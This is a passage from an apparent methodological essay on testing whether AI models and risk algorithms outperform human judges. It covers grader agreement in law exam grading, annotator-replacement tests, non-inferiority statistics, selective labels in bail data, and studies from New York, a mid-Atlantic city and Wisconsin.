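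A model can read a file in seconds, so giving human judges equal time makes little sense. It is more useful to choose between the time judges have now and the time they would need to do the job well. Members of the Board of Immigration Appeals decide at least five appeals per working day. A system that beats them on that schedule is better than overworked judges, but hiring more judges might close the gap. Beating judges who had half a day for each file would support a much stronger claim.

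Judges in an experiment may rush because they know their answers won't send anyone to prison. Lin and colleagues paid a bonus for accurate forecasts, but an evaluator can't reward accuracy on a question with no agreed answer. The evaluator could instead use decisions that judges made in real cases before the study began, and give the system the files those judges had.

Volokh expects that AI judges would have to write opinions to be credible, and human judges often have to write them already. Where the law requires reasons, the test should require them from both the model and the judge. If the model has to write an opinion while the judge only clicks "grant" or "deny", the two are doing different tasks, because a judge who writes out the reasons may find that they don't support the intended verdict.

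### Why matching one grader cannot show superiority

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter et al., 2026) tested whether a language model could grade law school exams. It used 205 students' answers from final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. According to the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, the professors had graded these exams themselves when they originally gave them, so the human grades came from actual grading with real stakes. OpenAI's GPT-5 then graded the same answers.

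With little guidance, the model's grades correlated with the professor's at .66 to .80, depending on the exam. With the professor's rubric, which lists what earns points, the correlations were .78 to .93. These are high, but they can't show whether the model grades better or worse than the professor. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Posner says "There isn't an objective grade", only a distribution of reasonable ones. The article also raises the question of who is mistaken when the professor and the model disagree. If the professor's grade is the only standard, every disagreement counts as the model's mistake.

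To see why, suppose that each exam answer does have a true quality, which could simply be the average of all the reasonable grades. The professor's grades have a correlation of *a* with true quality, and the model's have a correlation of *b*. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of grades is

*a* × *b*.

A correlation of .93 between a professor's grades and a model's could arise if either grader were perfect and the other correlated .93 with the correct grades, or if both correlated about .96 with the correct grades.

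Agreement between graders is harder to interpret when they share a rubric, because their errors are then probably related. If the rubric gives no credit for a clever argument that the professor overlooked, both graders will mark it down, and their agreement will rise because of a shared mistake. Posner acknowledges that a more structured rubric brings the machine closer to one professor's approach. Another professor might grade quite differently. Based on the 1968 study, a perfect copy of one professor would correlate at only about .76 (the square root of .58) with the average grade from a very large group of professors.

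Correlation also ignores the overall level of the grades. Nagl points out that a model could give every exam three points too many and still have a correlation of 1 with the professor's grades. This error would not affect how the exams are ranked, but it could change who passes.

A second human grading is more informative. One of the professors in the study regraded a single question, and the two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, although the gap was not statistically significant. Daniel Schwarcz, a co-author of the study, said in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) that nobody yet knew whether AIs were as reliable as humans at grading.

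With several graders, an evaluator can at least measure the model and the humans against the same standard. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) did this for a German public law exam, measuring agreement with the course instructor on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5's best agreement was .91, the same as that of human assistants who used the instructor's rubric. The comparison is fair, and the model matched the assistants at grading like the instructor, but the result rests on only 16 exams.

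Many studies instead measure the model's agreement with a human majority and the humans' agreement with one another, which Nagl criticizes as not like for like. In one set of legal research questions, models' agreement with the majority of three attorneys was .71 to .73, while the attorneys' agreement with each other was .64. Agreeing with a majority is easier, because a majority is less erratic than one person. In the earlier example of three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, an equally accurate outsider would agree with their majority in 73.8% of cases but with any one of them in only 68%. A model no better than the judges would therefore seem to be almost six points ahead.

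### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out a procedure that avoids this mismatch. They designed it for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases. With judges as the annotators, it works like this:

1. Leave out one judge, Judge A.
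2. In each case, score Judge A by the share of the remaining judges who gave the same verdict. Score the model in the same way.
3. Calculate the share of cases in which the model scored at least as well as Judge A, and the share in which Judge A scored at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance from Judge A's share, since human work is slower and more expensive. Then test whether the model's share is significantly larger than what is left. Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
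5. Repeat this for every judge, correct for having run several tests, and count the share of judges the model has beaten. It passes if that share is at least half.

On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

The cost allowance can make a large difference. Suppose three judges each decide the same 100 parole cases. They are unanimous in 64, and each judge is the lone dissenter in 12 of the other 36. The model sides with the majority in all 36 split cases but disagrees with all three judges in 18 of the unanimous ones.

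Compared with Judge A, the model is closer to the other two judges in 12 cases and further from them in 18, and the remaining 70 are ties. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 82% and Judge A's is 88%. After the expert allowance, the model has to beat only 68%, which it does comfortably (*p* is about .006). The numbers are the same for the other two judges. The model "beats" all three and passes with the highest possible score, even though each judge was closer to their colleagues than the model was.

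Such an allowance may be sensible for labeling research data, but it is hard to justify when an error could keep someone in prison. The high cost of a judge's time seems a poor reason to tolerate more errors in the most serious cases.

Removing the allowance wouldn't make this a test of better judgment. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority's verdict gets a perfect score for closeness. Nagl describes a study in which models graded Thai bar exam essays. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, 22 of 26 models graded in or near the range that the majority of three examiners preferred, and none adopted the third examiner's reading, which was also defensible. Scoring the models by closeness to the other examiners would give them credit for this whether or not the majority was right.

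Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers could make a model pass by choosing weak annotators. They ask researchers to describe the annotators and report how much those annotators agreed with one another.

### What the AltRA-Test changes

The original test requires the same people to judge every case, which courts rarely arrange. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version without this requirement. For each case, the evaluator draws three human verdicts at random, regardless of who gave them, and replaces one with the model's. The evaluator then compares agreement in the mixed panels with agreement in the all-human panels, and repeats the process on many random resamples of the cases. The model passes if the data show that replacing a human doesn't reduce agreement by more than a set margin.

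The margin is the largest increase in disagreement the model may cause, which by default is 10% of the disagreement among the humans. If agreement among the humans is .60, their disagreement is .40 and the margin is .04, so the data must rule out a mixed-panel agreement of .56 or less.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With their default prompt, 71 of the 201 model-dataset pairs passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. They also tried combinations of model and prompt on a set of images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Passing can therefore be a good sign of accuracy when there is a correct answer and the humans mostly know it.

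The test is harder to interpret for moral questions. In one dataset of people's verdicts on real-life ethical anecdotes, agreement was only .38. Replacing one person with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to .45, which suggests the model was closer to the group's shared view than a typical member was. But the group could be wrong, and Omar and colleagues say the test can't detect errors the model shares with the humans. The test can also hide disagreement between groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only one of them passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

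Both tests can justify replacing one member of a group with a model, but they can't show that the model judges better than the group, because they use the group's own verdicts as the standard. Calderon and colleagues treat outperforming humans as a separate question that needs a modified test.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) tries to determine without an answer key whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator, by comparing an upper limit on the annotator's accuracy with a lower limit on the model's. The upper limit can come from how often people agree. If two people are each right with probability *a* and their errors are independent, they must agree in at least *a*² of the cases. If they agree in only 64%, neither can be right more than 80% of the time, so a model shown to be right in more than 80% of cases would be better than they are. This reasoning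 assumes that each case has a correct answer and that errors are independent. Both assumptions may fail when judges with similar training weigh the same values.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

Suppose an evaluator has an acceptable standard of correctness, and the system and a human judge have both decided the same 200 cases.

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 130 | 30 |
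| System wrong | 18 | 22 |

The system is right in 160 cases (80%) and the human in 148 (74%), a lead of six percentage points. This lead comes entirely from the 30 cases that only the system gets right and the 18 that only the human gets right, since in the other 152 both are right or both are wrong.

If *b* and *c* are those two numbers and *n* is the number of cases, the lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of cases to another, is approximately

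√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Here the standard error is about 3.4 points. The 95% interval is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.7 to 12.7 points. An evaluator who mistakenly treated the two sides as separate samples, when both had decided the same cases, would get a wider interval, from about −2.2 to 14.2 points.

To show *superiority*, the whole interval must be above zero. This one isn't, so the data don't rule out that the human is slightly better. *Non-inferiority* means that the system is not worse than the comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. If that margin is five points, the system is non-inferior, because the whole interval is well above −5.

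With the same proportions in 800 cases, the system alone would be right in 120 and the human alone in 72. The lead would still be six points, but the interval would narrow to about 2.6 to 9.4 points, which would show superiority. If the true lead is six points, an evaluator would need roughly 515 cases for an 80% chance of showing superiority.

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that two deciders are equally good, though people sometimes treat it as proof. Suppose that in a study of 40 cases, the system alone is right in five and the human alone is right in another five. The difference in accuracy is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −15.5 to 15.5 percentage points. The system could be much worse than the human, so the study would fail to show non-inferiority at any reasonable margin.

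Choosing the margin is a value judgment. A margin of five percentage points means accepting up to 50 additional wrong decisions per 1,000. A city might accept that for parking fines in return for faster rulings, but a tribunal probably should not for asylum claims. If some errors are worse than others, the evaluator should base the margin on the total harm from errors instead of the percentage of correct decisions.

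### Sampling judges as well as cases

The intervals above account for luck in which cases the evaluator drew, but not in which judge took part. If one judge decided all 200 cases, the results support a claim only about that judge, who may be unusually good or bad.

People can judge the same case very differently. Nagl reports that 15 or 16 graders each marked the same 15 answers to a German practice exam on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart. The same model could therefore look very different depending on whether it was compared with the strictest grader or the most lenient. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, which covers studies of doctors with and without help from AI, accordingly treats participants and cases as separate parts of a study's design.

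To make a claim about judges in general, an evaluator has to add the variation between judges to the variation between cases. Suppose the system's true lead differs from judge to judge, with a standard deviation of six points. With *J* judges who share the cases evenly, the standard error becomes roughly

√(*s*² + 6²/*J*),

where *s* is the standard error from the cases alone. If the observed lead is again six points, the intervals are as follows.

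| Cases | Judges | 95% interval for the lead over judges in general |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | −7.6 to 19.6 |
| 800 | 1 | −6.2 to 18.2 |
| 200 | 12 | −1.5 to 13.5 |
| 800 | 12 | 1.2 to 10.8 |

With one judge, quadrupling the number of cases barely helps. Even the non-inferiority result no longer holds, because the intervals in the first two rows extend below −5. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat the variation between judges as known. A real study has to estimate that variation from its judges, which is impossible with only one.

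The judges should be a random sample of those the claim covers. Volunteers for a study of AI may be less busy or more interested in technology than their colleagues. If few judges agree to take part, the evaluator can narrow the claim to those who do.

### Fixing the test in advance

An evaluator who chooses the test after seeing the results can usually find one the system passes. In the 200-case example, the interval ended at −0.7, so the system would pass with a non-inferiority margin of one point and fail with a margin of half a point. An evaluator who already knew this could pick either margin and make it sound reasonable.

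Trying several measures creates a similar problem. If the system is no better than the humans, and each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that it is, the chance of at least one false win is about 23%. That chance also rises if the evaluator keeps adding cases and stops as soon as the interval lies entirely above zero.

The evaluator should therefore write down the comparator, the main measure, the margin and the number of cases before anyone sees a verdict. The evaluator should also state in this plan whether the human score is an average or a majority vote. The plan can include a test for non-inferiority, followed by a test for superiority only if the system passes the first.

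The plan should name the exact model and prompt as well. Al Zubaer and colleagues tested 27 models with several kinds of prompt, and the .91 for public law was the best result. With only 16 exams, the top score among so many attempts is probably partly due to luck. An evaluator can still try any number of models and prompts on one set of cases, as long as they then test only the best combination on a new set.

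## Estimating results when some outcomes were never observed

An evaluator needs an outcome for every case to count a system's right and wrong verdicts, but in bail cases the judge's decision often prevents one. Records show whether a released defendant returned to court or was arrested again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because of something extreme such as escape or death. The others appeared because they were in jail, so their attendance doesn't show that the judge was wrong to expect them to miss court.

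The problem of *selective labels* arises when outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain how it affects an algorithm in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. An evaluator wants to know the chance that a defendant with certain recorded characteristics will offend, but a model trained on released defendants estimates that chance only for such defendants whom a judge chose to release. The two chances can differ a great deal if judges are any good at choosing whom to release.

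Researchers have made more progress on bail than on most legal decisions because, as Hasday noted, its goal and outcomes are relatively clear. Experiments such as those comparing COMPAS with lay people avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using only defendants whose later records are known, but a test against real judges has to include the people they jailed, whose behavior if released was never observed.

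### How filling the gaps can flatter an algorithm

Suppose a judge hears 200 bail cases. The 100 defendants in group A have identical files, and so do the 100 in group B. In court, the judge notices that 40 people in group A can't say where they will be living. Half of those 40 would miss court if released, compared with 10% of the other 60. In group B, 20% would miss court, and nothing in the files or the courtroom shows which ones. The judge jails the 40 and releases everyone else. Six people from group A and 20 from group B then miss court.

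An evaluator compares this judge with an algorithm that has only the files. Among released defendants, 10% of group A and 20% of group B missed court, so the algorithm ranks group B as riskier. If it can jail 40 people, the same number as the judge, it jails 40 from group B and releases everyone in group A. To score the algorithm, the evaluator has to estimate whether the 40 people the judge jailed would have missed court, and assumes they would have behaved like released defendants with the same file.

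| | People jailed | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 40 | 26 |
| Algorithm, as the evaluator estimates it | 40 | 22 |
| Algorithm, in fact | 40 | 38 |

The evaluator would report that the algorithm reduces missed court dates by 15%, but using it would actually increase them by 46%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error, because it comes from the assumption about the jailed defendants.

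The error also depends on the judge being right that defendants with no address are more likely to miss court. If they weren't, the 40 would have had the same 10% risk as the rest of group A, and the estimate of 22 would be correct. The released defendants' records would be the same whether the judge was right or wrong.

Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling such cases. Here is the risk each would imply for group A, where the true figure is 26%.

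| Treatment of the 40 jailed defendants | What it assumes | Estimated risk in group A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome, an appearance | All would have come to court | 6% |
| Count them as failures to appear | None would have come | 46% |
| Leave them out | They are like the released defendants | 10% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who were unlikely to be released | The files contain everything that influenced the judge | 10% |
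| Copy the outcomes of similar released defendants | Similar files mean similar behavior | 10% |

In the Pennsylvania data, switching between these methods sometimes changed the predictions more than switching models did. But the methods performed almost identically on cases with known outcomes. Steging and Zbiegień used a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and all 15 combinations of method and model averaged between 9.8 and 11.5. Testing an algorithm on released defendants therefore can't show which assumption about jailed defendants is right.

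De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the usual statistical corrections require every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. That fails if, for example, a court never releases people charged with murder. They suggest treating the experts' prediction as the outcome where experts almost always agree. This is reasonable if the agreement comes from expertise, but if it comes from shared prejudice, the test would count that prejudice as correct. Either way, it would be a poor method for testing whether a system is better than judges, because it assumes that the judges were right in the cases it fills in.

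### Values that the score leaves out

Even if every outcome were known, an evaluator could mistake a difference in aims for an error in prediction, a problem called *omitted payoffs*. Suppose a judge considers a mistaken release three times as bad as a mistaken detention, and so jails defendants whose risk exceeds 25%. If the judge also thinks detention does twice as much harm when the defendant is raising small children alone, the threshold for a single parent rises to 40%.

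This judge will jail a childless defendant with a 30% risk of missing court and release a single parent with a 35% risk. If we count only missed court dates, the judge has ranked the two in the wrong order, and an algorithm that swapped them would appear to be an improvement, even though the judge may have known both risks exactly.

The law determines whether the judge was allowed to consider the children. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where bail judges may consider a defendant's characteristics only if they are relevant to the risk of misconduct before trial. Under such a rule, releasing the riskier parent is a legal error as well as a statistical one. Where the law gives judges more discretion, releasing that parent may not be an error of either kind.

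### Lenient and strict judges in New York

The best-known attempt to overcome these problems is the 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who used bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would miss court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

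One method relies on how courts assign cases. Which judge a defendant sees depends largely on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse get similar mixes of defendants. This is called quasi-random assignment because cases aren't assigned at random, but the result is much the same. Some of these judges are far more lenient than others, so researchers can observe what happened to many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed.

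Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court. Strict judges, who see similar defendants, release 80 of every 100, and 15 miss court. The researchers take the 90 people the lenient judges released and have the algorithm jail the 10 it rates riskiest. Both approaches then jail 20 people in 100. If six of the algorithm's 10 had missed court, 12 failures remain, compared with 15 under the strict judges. No missing outcomes have to be estimated, because the algorithm only jails people who were released, so their outcomes are known. In the real data, the algorithm was also better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional people to jail.

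Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated letting the algorithm make all the decisions, releasing defendants with the lowest predicted risk first. They estimated that it could reduce missed court dates, which they call "crime" for short, by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or reduce jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. These figures are percentages of the existing totals, not percentage points.

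The ranges come from different assumptions about people whom the algorithm would release but judges would jail. The high figures hold if these people would behave like released defendants with similar records, an assumption that failed for group A. The low figures hold if all of those whom even the lenient judges would jail would miss court. An estimate that stays well above zero under this harsh assumption is much more convincing than the high figure alone.

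The comparison with lenient judges also has a weakness, because the algorithm chooses only among people whom a lenient judge had already agreed to release. If lenient judges are good at noticing the few defendants who are sure to flee, the algorithm's results partly reflect the judges' skill.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reexamined New York bail decisions with weaker assumptions. An earlier version of the paper, first circulated in 2021, argues that because Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges, they had to assume that the judges had the same values and equally good private information. They also had to assume that a judge's values don't vary with the defendant's characteristics, which fails if a judge makes allowances for single parents.

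### Testing one judge at a time

Rambachan instead asks whether any set of values and any private information could explain a particular judge's decisions. The answer is always yes if every characteristic of a defendant may affect how much the judge minds jailing them, or if the jailed defendants might have done anything if released. No pattern of decisions can then prove a mistake. The researcher therefore has to specify which characteristics may affect the judge's values, as opposed to the judge's forecast, and find some limit on what the jailed defendants would have done.

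Other judges' cases can limit the estimate of how many jailed defendants would have missed court. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants of a certain type, and eight of the 90 miss court. Even if all 10 jailed defendants would also have missed court, the total would be no more than 18 in 100. A stricter judge who gets a similar 100 defendants releases 60, and three of them miss court. Subtracting those three from 18 leaves at most 15 of the 40 jailed defendants, or about 38%, who would have missed court.

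Now suppose the same judge often releases defendants of another type, and 45% of those released miss court. They presumably seemed the safest of their type to the judge, yet they are riskier than the people of the first type whom the judge jailed. If the two types differ only in ways that should affect the forecast, such as how often they missed court before, neither the judge's values nor anything the judge saw in the courtroom can justify these decisions. The judge could have jailed the same number of people with fewer missed court dates.

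Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. The true share could be higher, since the test detects only judges whose decisions can't be explained by any permitted values or information. In the earlier version, most of the mistakes involved defendants who were predictably very safe or very risky. The judges reacted too little to the difference between these two groups.

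Rambachan simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm and measured the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, under the worst assumptions about jailed defendants that the data allow. Automating only the extreme cases where the mistakes occurred did at least as well as the judges and sometimes up to 20% better. Automating all of the judges' decisions could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse for some choices of weights. Full automation might still do better in practice, but that can't be guaranteed from the data.

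Rejecting the 20% figure requires disputing the assumption about values. One common version allows a judge's values to depend on the defendant's race but assumes that prior misconduct affects only the judge's forecast. Someone who thinks repeatedly missing court also makes a defendant less deserving of the benefit of the doubt would not accept that, and some of the "mistakes" would then be value judgments.

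### The minority who beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to introduce a pretrial risk tool. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a preference for releasing more people would not help or hurt a judge in the comparison.

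Estimating how the algorithm would do requires knowing what some jailed defendants would have done. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of low-scoring defendants, and 10%, 12% and 14% of those they release get into trouble. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all of them gives an estimate of 16%. Researchers can repeat this at different cutoffs on the risk score to estimate the algorithm's results at any release rate.

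By this measure, overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years on the bench, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

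The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. They then jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. These findings illustrate Meehl's broken-leg problem, since some judges could recognize real exceptions but most could not.

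Extending a line in this way can give a badly wrong estimate if stricter judges are also more accurate. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* describes three hypothetical judges who each decide whether 1,000 people were negligent, 600 of whom were. The judge who finds the most people liable also makes the fewest mistakes. If these judges decided bail with the same error rates, their results would look like this.

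| | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest judge | 41% | 7% |
| Middle judge | 46% | 39% |
| Most lenient judge | 49% | 55% |

A straight line through these points gives a misconduct rate of more than 100% if everyone is released, when the true rate is 60%. Real data may contain a smaller error of the same kind that nobody would notice. This is less of a concern for Angelova and colleagues, who found their better judges spread evenly across the range of release rates and got similar results with other ways of extending the line.

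### What happens when judges see the scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organize the research on criminal justice algorithms around three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens when judges receive its predictions but still make the decision. A judge can predict better than a tool if what the judge notices in court improves the predictions more than noise and any poor use of the recorded facts worsen them. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that this balance differs from judge to judge.

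Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of how well six pretrial tools predict outcomes. Given one randomly chosen defendant who got into trouble and one who did not, the tools rated the first as higher risk 64% to 73% of the time. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that many such studies pay too little attention to how the outcomes came to be observed.

Giving judges the risk scores has had modest effects at most. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied their use in felony sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

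Part of the explanation was that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because people consider the young less culpable. Counting later crimes makes this leniency look like bad forecasting, but a judge could know a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still believe a long sentence is undeserved. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated judges' prediction errors.

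A recommendation can also change decisions without improving anyone's forecast. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice faces less blame if the person then commits a violent crime. Without that protection, some judges may have been jailing people partly to protect their own reputations. This is another goal that a count of crimes leaves out, though most people would not want to respect it.

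Judges also differ widely in how often they follow advice. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The same tool could therefore have quite different effects depending on the judge.

Comparing outcomes before and after a place adopts a tool rarely shows what effect the tool had. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. The paper adds that such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, which makes the tools' effect hard to isolate.

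### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Random assignment can isolate the effect of the advice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 first arrest cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases a defendant without payment.

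In the experiment, a decision counts as correct if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have gotten into trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not have. Nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but the experiment can still show whether advice reduces errors.

For example, suppose judges decide 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without, and give 750 signature bonds in each set. Without advice, 600 of those 750 people stay out of trouble and 150 do not. With advice, the numbers are 615 and 135, so there are 15 fewer misses. Because advice was assigned at random, about the same number of people in each set, *N*, would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Unnecessary cash bail therefore falls from *N* − 600 to *N* − 615, or 15 fewer false alarms. That makes 30 fewer errors in total, and the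 evaluator doesn't need to know *N* to calculate this. The calculation also requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not learn whether the judge received it.

In the real trial, advice left the judge's error rate unchanged, partly because it changed few decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% when seeing it, and imposed cash bail in 25% and 26% of cases, respectively. The recommendations were also no better than the judge's own decisions, so there was little reason to expect that following them more often would help.

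Nobody in the trial let the PSA decide alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still set limits on how it would have done, using the cases where it disagreed with the judge. Among the 943 cases where the judge had no advice, there were two kinds of disagreement:

- In 195, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. The outcomes are known.
- In 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. The outcomes on a signature bond are unknown.

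Assuming the PSA was right in all 89 cases with missing outcomes, it still made more errors than the judge if fewer than 53 of the other 195 people got into trouble. The PSA was usually harsher than the judge, so outcomes could be observed for most of their disagreements, and the missing ones mattered less.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this calculation and found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge when predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. This result also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If we count a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, the figure of 53 in the simple version falls to about 26, so the evidence against the PSA has to be stronger.

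The same method works for any system that can make a decision in each case, even if no judge ever saw its answers. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a large language model on the same cases, and it also classified them worse than the judge. That model dates from 2024 at the latest, so the result may not hold for current ones. But the result suggests that being able to read a case file and write plausible reasons isn't enough to forecast what a defendant will do. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from the trial, and they present their results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

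### Why the New York and Wisconsin results can both hold

The Wisconsin trial and the study by Kleinberg and colleagues tested different systems, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The New York algorithm searched a very large number of local cases for complicated patterns. The PSA is a points table whose weights, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, appear to have been rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The New York result came from a model built for that city, and it doesn't show that a simpler national tool will outperform judges in another.

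The two studies also treated the threshold differently. Kleinberg and colleagues let their algorithm jail only as many people as the judges did. The PSA's recommendations used their own threshold and would have imposed cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. A tool can be better than a judge at ranking defendants and still make more errors if its threshold is too low.

For example, suppose 20 defendants in 100 would miss court. A judge imposes cash bail on 25 defendants, including eight of those 20, and so makes 29 errors (17 false alarms and 12 misses). A tool recommends cash bail for 36, including 12 of the 20, and so makes 32 errors (24 false alarms and eight misses). But if the 25 defendants the tool rates riskiest include nine who would miss court, limiting it to those 25 would reduce its errors to 27. Since the PSA's extra errors were mostly false alarms, a low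 threshold may partly explain its results in Dane County. A county in that position could try raising the threshold before giving up on the tool.

The judges also differed. If 10% of judges in one city can beat an algorithm, a trial with a few judges may easily include some who are better than average. The New York figures depend on assumptions about jailed defendants and judges' values, while the Wisconsin comparison relies mostly on random assignment. This makes the Wisconsin result more secure for the place and tool it covers, but it provides less evidence about what a better algorithm could do.

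### What missed court dates and arrests measure

All of these studies use proxies for flight and danger. A count of missed court dates, for example, includes both defendants who left the state and defendants who mixed up the day and came in the next morning. If the law is concerned with flight, the judge was supposed to prevent only the first kind. A judge who releases forgetful people and jails the few who are likely to run would do badly on this measure. An evaluator could estimate how often missed dates are not flight by checking, in a random sample, how many of the defendants soon returned on their own.

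*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* illustrates a different flaw in arrest data with a simple model in which arrests depend on both a person's behavior and their neighborhood. Suppose that in each of two neighborhoods, 20 of every 100 released defendants commit a crime, but police arrest half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates are then 10% and 5%. An algorithm that rates people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky will predict arrests better than a judge who treats the two groups alike, even though the judge is right that both groups are equally likely to commit a crime.

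Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crime, only new violent crime, or a combination weighted by the harm to society, so their finding is unlikely to depend on one badly chosen outcome. But measures that come from arrests can all share the same bias, and agreement among them can't rule it out. Surveys of victims or defendants would be a more independent check, at least on how far arrest rates differ from rates of offending.

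### Fewer crimes or fewer people in jail

The bail evidence supports a fairly strong claim about prediction, that a substantial number of judges in New York and the mid-Atlantic city ranked some defendants less accurately than an algorithm would have. For the extreme cases in New York, this holds under weak assumptions about the people the judges jailed. It doesn't hold for every judge or every tool, as the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm and the Wisconsin trial show.

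In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, a city could use a better ranking to cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% or its jail population by up to 41.9%, or it could choose a smaller reduction in each. People who give great weight to the presumption of innocence will want to use most of the improvement to release people, while others may want to use it to protect the public.

Either choice would also change who goes to jail. At the same jailing rate, the algorithm can improve on the judges only by jailing some people they would have released and releasing others they would have jailed. If age predicts risk, many of the newly jailed may be young. A legislature could decide that youth shouldn't count against a defendant at a bail hearing, even if more defendants miss court dates as a result. An evaluator could estimate how many more dates would be missed, but a court that followed the legislature's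 rule would not be making a forecasting error.

O'Neil, a critic of these tools quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, says that when to jail people before trial is a philosophical and political question, and that it is hard to write an algorithm where humans have no consensus. But someone still has to set a threshold for detention, and a judge who sets one without stating it is also acting without consensus. An algorithm requires its designers to write the threshold down, which makes it easier for a legislature or a defendant's lawyer to challenge.

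## Testing legal decisions against an answer fixed in advance

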